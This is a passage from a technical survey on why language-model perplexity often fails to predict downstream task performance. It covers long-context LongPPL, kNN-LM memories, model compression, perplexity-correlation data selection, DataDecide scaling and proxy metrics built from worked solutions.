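Models with very different perplexities can score similarly after fine-tuning. In an extreme example, *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models trained by federated training, in which many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, with one trained in the ordinary way on the same data. All had only 16 million parameters. Their perplexity on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384, but after fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding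 tasks, their scores ranged only from 50.0 to 53.1.

Across 27 models, Spearman's rho between perplexity and GLUE score was −0.25. Lower perplexity went with slightly higher scores, but the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. When Großer and colleagues froze the models and trained only a final layer, rho was +0.38, so models with worse perplexity tended to score higher. Perplexity on the GLUE texts themselves, measured before any fine-tuning, agreed closely with the original ranking (rho = 0.93).

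Five models that started from random weights, with no pretraining, scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after full fine-tuning. Pretraining made no visible difference to the score, so no measurement of the pretrained models could have predicted it.

Großer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned scores can mislead researchers comparing pretraining methods, and that measurements closer to the pretraining objective deserve more attention. A developer who cares only about the fine-tuned model would instead conclude from the same numbers that better pretraining was not worth paying for at this size and with this much task data.

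Some of the difference returned when the models were fine-tuned on only 1 per cent of the GLUE training examples. The ordinarily trained model, which had by far the lowest perplexity, scored 44.7, and the four federated models tested scored between 33.9 and 40.9. Perplexity still did not predict the order of those four, and the one with the lowest perplexity had the lowest score.

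## Why perplexity and task performance can diverge

Some of the mismatches described so far had causes specific to individual cases, such as a corpus that excluded curly brackets or a set of models too similar to rank. Others follow from the definition of perplexity. Perplexity averages over every token in a text, although a task may depend on only a few of them. It is calculated from the probability of one text, so it doesn't show how a model would choose between several answers on a multiple-choice test. It also measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, but a model in use has to continue its own.

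### A few tokens that matter

Suppose two models read a report of 1,000 tokens, and the user needs only one figure from it, which takes up a single token. The first model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.006, a difference of 5 nats. If the models do equally well on the other 999 tokens, the second model's average loss is only 0.005 nats higher, and its perplexity 0.5 per cent higher. If the second model's loss were 0.01 nats lower on each of the other tokens, it would have the lower perplexity despite missing the figure. Frequent words account for much of the total loss, as the Pythia results on Paloma showed, so small gains on them can outweigh a large loss on one rare token.

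Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that most transformers in common use must have cases where perplexity is almost perfect but the output is wrong. Their example is copying a string of 0s and 1s. The proof relies on an earlier result that changing one symbol in a string has less and less effect on the model's output as the string gets longer. If a model can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, there is a length beyond which it will also write all zeros when the string contains a single 1. With a string of 1,000 symbols, a model that gives each 0 a probability of 0.999 and the lone 1 a probability of 0.001 copies the string incorrectly, yet its average loss is only about 0.008 nats per symbol and its perplexity is 1.008, close to the perfect score of 1.

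The researchers tested this on a small transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared strings of zeros with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two kinds of string converged, but the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

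### Long documents

Developers who adapt a model to read longer documents than it was pretrained on have often reported low perplexity on long text as evidence that the adaptation worked. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity ranked such models differently from tests of finding an answer in a long input. On one of those tests, accuracy fell steeply as the input grew, and perplexity barely reflected the fall. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared three models built for long inputs and found that perplexity was inconsistent with performance on most tasks, including question answering and summarisation. LLaMA2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. Most words in a long document are predictable from the last page or so, and a model that cannot use the earlier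 text still predicts them well.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* using LongEval, a benchmark in which a model has to look up the number stored under a given label. Most tokens in the expected response only repeat the wording of the question. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the rest of the response was almost unrelated to accuracy.

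Ordinary text doesn't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues had a strong model find them. For each token, the model computes two probabilities, one given the whole document so far and one given only the last 4,096 tokens:

gain = ln p(token | whole document so far) − ln p(token | last 4,096 tokens)

A token counts as a key token if the gain is above 2 and the logarithm of the first probability is above −2. This means the distant text must raise the token's probability by a factor of more than 7.4, to above 0.135. If a name has a probability of 0.7 with the whole document and 0.02 without it, the gain is 3.6, so it is a key token. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001, the gain is 3.9, but the rule excludes the token because it is hard to predict even with the whole document. On LongEval, this rule separated the answer tokens from the others with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

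LongPPL is perplexity computed only on the key tokens. Fang and colleagues computed it for a range of models on 50 US government reports, using the same reference model each time to choose the key tokens. They then compared it with the models' scores on three long-document benchmarks. The table gives the Pearson correlations, which should be negative if lower perplexity goes with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench (mostly realistic tasks) | LongEval (looking up values) | RULER (mostly retrieval) |
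|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Extra weight on tokens that gain from distant text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Extra weight alone helped much less than dropping the other tokens. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in the reports had a gain above 2. If 5 per cent of tokens had a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1, they would contribute only about a fifth of the weighted average.

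The key tokens, those that distant text makes easier to predict, also mattered in training. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books, with and without extra weight on these tokens. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46 per cent with the extra weight and 24 per cent without it. When the training text was scientific papers, the difference was only 2 percentage points.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LongPPL to plan training in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*. They fitted a scaling law to the LongPPL of 100 small models that had continued pretraining on long sequences. The law predicted the logarithm of LongPPL for a model more than three times larger with an average error below 2 per cent. They then trained that larger model on about 100 billion tokens of long sequences. Its RULER scores generally rose as LongPPL fell, and checkpoints with more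 of this training generally still did better after fine-tuning. All these checkpoints came from one run, so the result doesn't show that LongPPL can be used to choose between different models.

Averaging over fewer tokens also makes the measurement noisier. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that documents with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable and sometimes extremely large values, and leaves those documents out. LongPPL is a poor substitute for ordinary perplexity when the text is short. In a comparison of step-by-step reasoning strategies, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

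### Variants of a single base model

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, argue that earlier studies found no relationship between perplexity and task performance because they compared models with different origins. They started every experiment from the same Llama-2-7B model, applied ten methods of extending its input from 4,000 to at least 32,000 tokens, and used the same training data for the methods that required fine-tuning. Lower perplexity on long books then generally went with better performance. Across the ten variants in their results, Spearman's rho between the perplexity ranking and the score ranking is 0.84 for RULER and 0.81 for a "needle in a haystack" test, where the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text.

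Some of these variants barely worked, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. One had a perplexity of 14.52 and scored 0.72 out of 100 on RULER. The five best-performing ones, which all adjust how the model encodes the position of each token, had nearly equal perplexities:

| Variant | Perplexity | Needle in a haystack | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 |
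| PI | 5.85 | 42.1 | 57.7 |
| YaRN | 5.85 | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| NTK-64K | 5.93 | 69.1 | 60.0 |

PI and YaRN have the same perplexity, but their RULER scores differ by 21 points. NTK-64K has the highest perplexity of the five and the highest RULER score.

Lu and colleagues also found that perplexity can stop tracking task performance when a method lets each token use only part of the earlier text. LM-Infinite restricts each token to a window of recent text plus the first few tokens. As inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, its perplexity on books rose only from 6.30 to 6.71, a loss increase of 0.06 nats per token, while its RULER score fell from 81 to 12.

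Perplexity is a poor way to compare models from different developers because they differ in how well they predict ordinary sentences, and those differences are much larger than the small effect of distant text on average perplexity. Most of these differences disappear when the models are all variants of one base model, so perplexity can at least separate the methods that work from those that fail. It remains a weak guide among the methods that work, as it was for the 26 similar models that Bertsch and colleagues tested on long documents.

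Domain shift makes the averaging problem worse when it mainly affects the tokens that the task needs. A model trained on web pages can already handle the grammar of a medical text but is likely to get the drug names wrong. If drug names make up 2 per cent of the tokens and the model's loss on them is 2 nats higher than a specialist model's, these tokens raise its average loss by only 0.04 nats. The newly common words that Lazaridou and colleagues tracked are a real example of this imbalance.

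### Higher loss and safer answers

Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by computing the model's loss on each option and taking the option with the lowest loss as its answer, so only the order of the losses matters. Suppose that early in training the correct answer has a loss of 2.0 nats and the best wrong answer 2.5, and that later these rise to 2.6 and 3.6. If each answer is a single token, the perplexity of the correct one has risen from 7.4 to 13.5. But the correct answer has also gone from 1.6 to 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, so the model now picks it by a wider margin.

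Ni, Liu and colleagues observed this divergence in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (November 2025). The paper is mainly about diffusion language models, but this result concerns ordinary models that predict the next token. They trained one with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. When it began to overfit, its loss on held-out text rose. Its loss on the options of multiple-choice questions rose too, but faster for the wrong options than for the right ones, so the gap between them kept widening. The pattern was the same on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. In several such runs, scores on HellaSwag and MMLU kept improving after the held-out loss had started to rise, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a model that scored worse on these tests.

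Loss and benchmark scores can also rank training data differently. Ni and colleagues trained models on low-, medium- and high-quality selections of web text, each with 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times. Benchmark scores improved with text quality, but the model trained on the medium-quality selection had the lowest loss.

Training on repeated text may make a model overconfident about some passages, which raises its cross-entropy loss sharply when it is wrong. A model that gives the real next token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 loses an extra 2.3 nats, even if its top guess is wrong in both cases. So the single curve between loss and accuracy that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found for repeated text cannot hold for runs in which loss and accuracy rise together.

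Overfitting eventually harms task performance. When Ni and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same 1 billion tokens 96 times, those with 8 billion parameters scored worse than those with 1 billion. In such cases, rising held-out loss is an early warning that ability will decline, but a poor indicator of when the decline begins.

Veličković and colleagues worked out how much extra accuracy a model needs to justify extra confidence. They take a question with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability c. If the model is right a share a of the time, its loss is

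L = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

On two-choice questions, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that is right 75 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 0.79. A developer choosing by perplexity would therefore take the less accurate model. At a confidence of 0.95, a model needs an accuracy of about 81 per cent to match the first model's loss. A real model's confidence varies from question to question, so these calculations illustrate the effect but do not predict its size.

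Researchers tested how domain shift affects the relationship between loss and accuracy by training a small transformer to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 symbols, and they saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of up to 16 symbols, loss and accuracy had a Pearson correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints. On strings of 128 symbols the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the highest losses on them and was among the most confident.

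The task is artificial, and transformers are known to have trouble extending it to longer strings, so the size of the reversal may not carry over to ordinary text. The cause should still apply, because a model learns how confident to be from its training data. On unfamiliar text, its confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls, and each confident mistake adds a large loss. Ni's results show that loss and accuracy can diverge even without domain shift, and the string results suggest that domain shift makes the divergence worse.

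### When a model continues its own text

Researchers compute perplexity by giving the model the real text up to each position. If the model badly mispredicts a date, the mistake counts once, and the model reads the correct date before predicting the next word. When a model generates text, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each token of writing something that spoils the passage, such as a contradiction, its chance of writing 150 tokens without doing so is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Perplexity measures the probability the model assigns to real text, so it does not capture how a mistake affects everything the model writes after it.

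Research on a method called kNN-LM shows how far the two can come apart. The method adds a memory to a finished language model. It stores every position in a collection of text, with the model's internal representation of the words so far and the word that came next. To predict a new word, it finds the stored positions most similar to the current one and turns the words that followed them into a second set of probabilities. It then mixes the two:

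p = λ × p(memory) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced kNN-LM, which combines a language model's predictions with those from a memory of stored examples. It reports that adding the memory lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.96 to 16.06. In one of its examples, the model assigned the correct word a probability of 0.124 and the memory assigned it 0.998. If the memory has a weight of λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.34, which raises the word's log-probability by about 1 nat. At the same weight, a useless memory lowers a word's log-probability by at most 0.29 nats, because the mixture keeps at least three quarters of the model's own probability. Perplexity can therefore improve because of large gains on a few words, even if predictions for most words get slightly worse.

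Perplexity can fall even when a model's predictions get worse on most tokens. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) added a memory of 117 million entries to a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The memory lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but it raised the probability of the correct token in only 42 per cent of cases and lowered it in the other 58. This could happen if, for example, 42 of every 100 tokens gained 0.5 nats of log-probability each and the other 58 lost 0.085 each. The average loss would then fall by 0.16 nats, which is about what a drop from 14.8 to 12.6 requires.

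The researchers then had the model write. They gave it the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and let it produce the next 150, with and without the memory:

| Measure of the generated text | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (similarity to human text, higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity according to GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| RankGen (relevance to the opening, higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 |
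| Overlap with names in the real text (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A second model, TRIME, which trains its memory and language model together, also reduced perplexity from 17.0 to 15.5 without writing better text. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations from GPT-2 and preferred the version without the memory 51 per cent of the time. The test was too small to rule out a modest preference either way, and all three editors agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. Both versions made serious errors, including a continuation written without the memory in which a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742.

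Wang and colleagues also measured how the memory behaved as the generated text grew longer. Its probabilities spread more evenly over the possible next tokens, and did so faster than the model's own. Its predictions also differed more from the model's. They attribute this to the memory holding positions from real Wikipedia articles, which the model's own writing gradually stops resembling.

By that account, generation itself causes a domain shift that grows with the length of the output. An unfamiliar subject should increase the shift, because the model would make more mistakes early on and then build on them. Wang and colleagues tested only Wikipedia text and say their findings may differ for stories or dialogue, so the effect of an unfamiliar subject is still an inference.

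*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) later tested kNN-LM on 22 datasets, adding memories of up to 610 million tokens to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The memories lowered perplexity and could help on tasks that mostly require recall, but they did not improve reasoning. When models with a memory answered reasoning questions correctly, the cause was often an accidental association in the stored text. Looking up similar passages makes many next words easier to predict, but does little for a question whose answer the model has to work out.

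### Pruned and quantized models

Compression can leave perplexity almost unchanged while damaging particular abilities. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Developers had reported that they could prune half of a model's weights, or store them in 3 or 4 bits each, with little effect on perplexity. In 2023, Jaiswal and colleagues tested such models on tasks that require knowledge. Every pruning method they tried considerably reduced performance, in some cases after removing only 25 to 30 per cent of the weights, while quantization did less harm. Pruned models could still find and summarise information in the prompt, even with half of their weights removed.

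Perplexity averages the loss over all tokens, so it can hide a large loss on the few tokens that matter for a task. Suppose one token in 200 depends on a fact the model has to remember, and compressing the model cuts the probability of that token from 0.6 to 0.2. The loss on that token rises by 1.1 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0055 and perplexity by about 0.6 per cent. If a wrong token now has a probability of 0.5, the model will answer a question about that fact incorrectly. The model needs to remember much less when the fact is in the prompt, because it can copy it.

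In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, perplexity misranked finance models on numerical questions, which shows that the problem persisted in 2026 and affects quantized models too. Perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text, which differs from those questions in both subject and type of task, so the result cannot show how much of the error came from domain shift. There is reason to expect that some did, because methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights, and they preserve the model's behaviour best on text like that sample. Perplexity measured on similar text will therefore tend to understate the damage on other text.

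## Proxies built for the task instead of for general text

Perplexity on text chosen for the task is as smooth as perplexity on general text and takes as little compute to measure. A developer can measure likelihood on websites where low loss has correlated with high test scores, on the correct answers to test questions, or on complete worked solutions.

According to *DataDecide*, developers usually compare training corpora more directly, by training small models of one size on each corpus, testing them, and assuming that the ranking will hold for a large model. The makers of Llama 3 instead fitted scaling laws to models of several sizes and extrapolated the scores. Both methods are expensive when the tests are hard, because small models can only guess at the answers and larger ones are needed. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports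 that teams working on reasoning use trial models with up to 15 billion parameters, and that a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens can cost more than $50,000.

### Choosing text by how well it predicts scores

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, looked for good training text without training any models. Most developers' training mixtures aren't public, but anyone can look up a public model's benchmark scores and measure its loss on a web page. The researchers used a model's loss on a site as a proxy for the model's unknown training data.

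They assume that a model's error on a benchmark depends on its losses only through one weighted sum, which makes this a single-index model:

errorᵢ = f(θ₁xᵢ₁ + θ₂xᵢ₂ + … + θ_D xᵢ_D + noise)

Here xᵢⱼ is the loss of model i on website j in bits per byte, θⱼ is the weight of that site, and f is an unknown increasing function. Because f is increasing, the model with the lowest weighted sum also has the lowest expected error, so the researchers don't need to know the shape of f.

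The weights can then serve as the proportions of a training mix. If site A has a weight of 0.7 and site B a weight of 0.3, a model trained on 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B has a training loss of 0.7 times its loss on A plus 0.3 times its loss on B. This is the same weighted sum that predicts error, so lowering the training loss lowers the predicted error. The argument requires that no weight is negative, and it assumes that a relationship observed among existing models will still hold for a new one trained on the chosen sites.

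The method has four steps:

1. Measure the loss of 90 public models on up to 25 pages from each of 9,841 websites, and average it for each site.
2. Give each site a coefficient for how well its losses order the models by benchmark error.
3. Take every page from the site with the highest coefficient, then from the next site, and so on until there are enough tokens. No page repeats, because duplicated text tends to make models worse.
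4. Train a small, fast classifier called fastText to distinguish pages from chosen and rejected sites, and use it to pick individual pages from a larger collection.

The coefficient for site j adds up a term for every pair of models k and l:

γⱼ = Σ sign(errorₖ − errorₗ) × (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l))

The ranks order the models by their loss on site j, with rank 1 for the lowest. Suppose three models have errors of 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If their loss ranks on a site are 1, 2 and 3, γ is 8, counting each pair in both directions. With ranks of 2, 1 and 3 it is 4, and with 3, 2 and 1 it is −8. Without ties, γ is Spearman's rho between losses and errors multiplied by N(N² − 1)/3, where N is the number of models, so sorting sites by γ or by rho gives the same order. Using ranks also limits the effect of extreme losses, which made estimates from the raw values unstable.

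Thrush and colleagues prove that sorting sites by γ puts them, on average, in the order of their true weights if the losses on different sites are independent and normally distributed. Real losses are far from independent, since a strong model predicts almost every site better than a weak one. The coefficients therefore partly measure the models' general strength. The ten most predictive sites for ARC Easy included two children's hospitals, an animal hospital and several eye-care practices, which have no obvious connection to school science.

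### What the selected text achieved

In the first experiments, Thrush and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each. They tested the models on ARC Easy, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), SciQ (science questions) and five language versions of LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The table gives each selection method's average rank over these eight tests (lower is better).

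| Selection of training text | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Random pages | 3.75 |
| Pages in the language of the test | 4.00 |
| DSIR (pages with wording like that of the test) | 4.50 |
| Hand-designed classifier, English pages only | 3.75 |
| Hand-designed classifier, any language | 3.25 |
| Hand-designed classifier, pages in the language of the test | 1.375 |
| Perplexity correlations | 1.75 |

DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of filtering web text, trained the hand-designed classifier to prefer text resembling simple explanations on Reddit and a collection of instructions and answers. The classifier did slightly better than the correlations only when researchers also specified which language to keep. Selecting text by correlation favoured the target language without this instruction. With French LAMBADA as the target, 17 per cent of the selected text was French, compared with 10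 per cent of the whole collection.

The selection had to work for a model much smaller than most of those used to make it, as only 8 of the 90 public models had fewer than 160 million parameters. The sample was also less varied than 90 separately trained models would be, since it included many partly trained checkpoints from a single Pythia run.

Data-selection methods often do well in small experiments but fail at larger sizes or in other settings. To guard against this, the researchers published a plan for larger experiments before running them, which committed them to reporting failures. They chose a new collection of web text from DataComp-LM and a new target, the average of 22 benchmarks, and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They departed from the plan by using their own training and evaluation code.

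The method outperformed the hand-designed classifier on the raw collection, and its advantage grew with model size. The method brought no benefit on text that DataComp-LM had already filtered heavily.

The difference comes from the spread of the coefficients, which could range from about −0.33 to 0.33 in these experiments. In the raw collection they ran from −0.07 to 0.32, so the method could separate useful sites from poor ones. In the filtered collection they ran from 0.23 to 0.33, with most above 0.29 (a rho of about 0.87). Loss on almost any of these sites ordered the models nearly as the benchmarks did, so the sites differed little in usefulness. A developer can compute the coefficients before training anything to see whether selection is likely to help.

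Thrush and colleagues also tested how well the weighted losses predict the ranking of public models they had left out of the fit. Across the eight tests, R² ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.92 for the plain average of a model's loss over all sites. The weighted losses did better on seven of the eight tests, usually by 0.01 to 0.04. They conclude that even a small advantage over average loss can be enough to select better training text.

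The predictions worked for models with unusual designs, such as Mamba, but were much less accurate for several models with unusual training data, including models trained on many languages, on code, or on text written by GPT-4. Such models can be much better or worse at a test than their fit to ordinary web pages suggests. The method is therefore least reliable for developers who plan to train on unusual data.

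### Scoring the correct answers

Measuring the model on the test questions themselves ties the proxy more closely to the target. Task loss, the loss on the correct answer, can fall long before accuracy rises. *DataDecide* uses it to predict the accuracy of large models in two steps, where C is training compute and the other symbols are constants fitted to small models:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

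The second formula is an S-shaped curve. With b = 0.25 (the score for guessing among four options), a = 0.75, k = −4 and L₀ = 1, a model with a task loss of 2.5 nats scores 25.2 per cent. At a loss of 2.0 it scores 26.3 per cent, which would be hard to tell from guessing on most tests, even though the fall in loss is easy to measure. At a loss of 1.0 it scores 62.5 per cent.

Predicting task loss first, then accuracy from that loss, made extrapolation much more accurate. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this two-step method had an average relative error of 6.5 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent for predicting accuracy directly from compute. But for the same compute, the two-step method did not choose better corpora than simply ranking small models of one size. Ranking fails only when one corpus overtakes another as models grow, and this seems to have happened too rarely for scaling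 laws to gain an advantage.

To test such choices, the project trained 1,050 models: 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random starting points. Many of the corpora are variants of one another, such as Dolma with its code or its Reddit posts removed. The project ranked the corpora by the average score of the three largest models trained on each, and treated that ranking as correct. Averaging matters because scores from repeated runs of the largest models on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

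Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters put about 80 per cent of pairs in the right order, but the compute needed to choose well between corpora varied by test. The ranking on ARC Easy could be predicted with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models needed, while smaller models of any size barely predicted the ranking on BoolQ.

The project then replaced accuracy at small scale with scores based on the probability of each answer option. An invented question shows how they differ. Two small models give these probabilities to the correct answer and to three wrong ones:

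| | Model trained on corpus A | Model trained on corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Wrong answers | 0.030, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.050, 0.020, 0.020 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Margin over the best wrong answer | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Correct answer's share of the total | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Total for all the answers | 0.070 | 0.130 |

Both models get the question wrong by the same margin, but the second gives the correct answer twice the probability, perhaps because corpus B contains more text on the subject. At small scale, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers were at least as good as the other scores for choosing a corpus. The total can work even though it counts wrong answers in a model's favour, because a model trained on text about a subject gives higher probability to the wrong answers too.

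With these scores, small runs ordered more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly on tests including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, using 0.01 per cent of the compute of the largest models. The scores also worked for two programming tests, where decisions based on the accuracy of small models were no better than chance. On two common mathematics tests, decisions stayed close to chance even with these scores.

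The advantage shrank as the small models grew. When they were close in size to the largest models, accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers usually led to better choices, and the probability of the correct answer sometimes became a worse guide. This would be expected if small models differ mainly in which subjects their training data covered, while larger ones also differ in whether they can tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. The same weakness appears in a more extreme form in Ni and colleagues' overfitted models, which became more accurate while their loss on the correct answers rose.

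### Scoring a worked solution

A short answer such as "42" gives a small model very little to predict and is an unusual kind of text. Koh and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's loss was 74.7 per cent lower on step-by-step solutions than on the answers supplied with five reasoning benchmarks. They take this as a sign that the solutions are more like pretraining text. When the supplied answers were very unlike pretraining text, the loss on them was as noisy as accuracy.

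rBridge has a much stronger model write a solution to each problem and measures the small model's loss on every token of that solution. It weights each loss by the probability the strong model gave the same token. Because the two models may split text into tokens differently, rBridge spreads the strong model's probabilities over individual characters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens. It then rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1.

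If the strong model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.40, their weights become 1, 0.34 and 0. A small model with losses of 2, 3 and 5 nats on these tokens would contribute 2, 1.0 and 0 to the total. The third token is ignored on the assumption that it was a matter of wording or layout. That assumption could fail when the strong model is uncertain about the decisive step.

In one test, Koh and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models to predict the accuracy of 13-billion-parameter models on six reasoning benchmarks. They trained both on the same data and compared them at the same 15 points in training, between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion tokens.

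| What they measured on the small model | R² of the fitted curve | Average error on held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.304 | 3.7 points |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answer | 0.485 | 5.2 points |
| Loss on the worked solution, unweighted | 0.867 | 1.5 points |
| rBridge | 0.874 | 1.4 points |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the choice of text rather than the weights. All the points come from one run at each size, which makes a close fit easier to obtain, and a held-out point usually has close neighbours among the fitted ones.

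In a harder test, Koh and colleagues applied the fitted curves to a second corpus. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on it and used the curves to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. The predictions ranked the two corpora correctly on all five benchmarks, while the unweighted loss did so on four. The original corpus was better on four of the five, so always choosing it would have done as well as the unweighted loss. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted score was 54.3 per cent and the actual score was 44.6 per cent.

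The largest comparison used the 25 corpora of *DataDecide* and the average of two tests, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8 per cent, and the best alternative needed at least 100 times as much compute to match it. The smallest models had 3.7 million parameters and trained on 87 million tokens, which took about 3 millionths of the target model's compute. At that size, decisions based on the models' accuracy on the tests were close to chance. Having the strong model write the solutions cost less than $10 per benchmark.

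### Eighty statistics from one reading

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to rank 18 finished reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The models came from six families, ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and covered six methods of further training after pretraining. The six benchmarks included competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), olympiad programming (USACO) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

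Loss on 10 million tokens of FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages, ranked these models poorly, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.36. rBridge did no better, at 0.33 in the researchers' own reproduction. Unweighted loss on worked solutions was also weak. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its correlation was in the right direction but only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for loss on FineWeb.

The text that worked well for one run of a base model therefore failed across finished models from different developers. A likely reason is that, as with instruction tuning, further training changes each model's confidence and phrasing, and so its loss, by a different amount.

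Patel and colleagues therefore looked at more than the loss. As a model reads an expert's solution, they record ten measurements at every token. These include whether the expert's token was the model's first choice or among its top 2, 3 or 5, how high the model ranked it, how evenly the model spread its probability, and how much probability it gave to a wrong first choice. They average each measurement over the solution in eight ways, which weight the tokens differently, for example by how common a token is or how uncertain the model was. That makes 80 statistics:

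statistic = Σ (measurement at token t × weight at token t) / Σ (weight at token t)

Suppose a model gives the four words of "the discriminant is 49" probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.4. Its first choice matches the expert's on every word except "discriminant", so unweighted agreement is 75 per cent. If each word has a weight of 1 minus its probability, the weights are 0.1, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.6, and agreement falls to 0.9/1.85, or 49 per cent, because "discriminant", the least probable word, has the largest weight.

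Three strong open models wrote the expert solutions. The researchers used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using all of it. They kept solutions with wrong answers because a developer would not always have perfect experts.

Patel and colleagues chose a statistic or fitted a combination on four of the six benchmarks and calculated rho on the other two, to avoid judging a statistic on the benchmarks used to choose it. They repeated this for all 15 ways of holding out two benchmarks. Each time, they used a random 60 per cent of the models to choose or fit and all 18 for the final score, and they repeated the random draw 20 times.

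| Proxy | Average rho | Range over the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on FineWeb | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.64 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

The learned combination is a weighted sum of the statistics, with weights fitted to rank pairs of models correctly. The most frequently chosen single statistic was how often a model's first choice matched the expert's token, with slightly more weight on rare tokens. A change in a model's confidence doesn't affect this statistic if the order of its candidate tokens stays the same, which may explain part of the statistic's advantage over loss.

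The cross-validation protects against choosing a statistic that works on one benchmark by luck, but less well against learning which models are strong. Most of the models in the final score had already been used to choose the statistic, and a model that does well on four reasoning benchmarks will probably do well on two more.

The main comparison also leaves out two simple alternatives, ranking the models by number of parameters and ranking them by average score on the four benchmarks used for the choice. Six of the 18 models were plain Qwen3 models of increasing size, so ranking by size might do fairly well. Without results for these two rankings, it is hard to say how much of the 0.81 comes from reading the solutions.

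### Ranking corpora and forecasting a training run

Patel and colleagues also applied their statistics to the 25 corpora of *DataDecide*, using small models with 4 to 90 million parameters and solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The best statistic was agreement among the model's top five choices, with more weight on common tokens. It put more than 85 per cent of pairs of corpora in the right order with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. It also did better than rBridge at most budgets where both had results.

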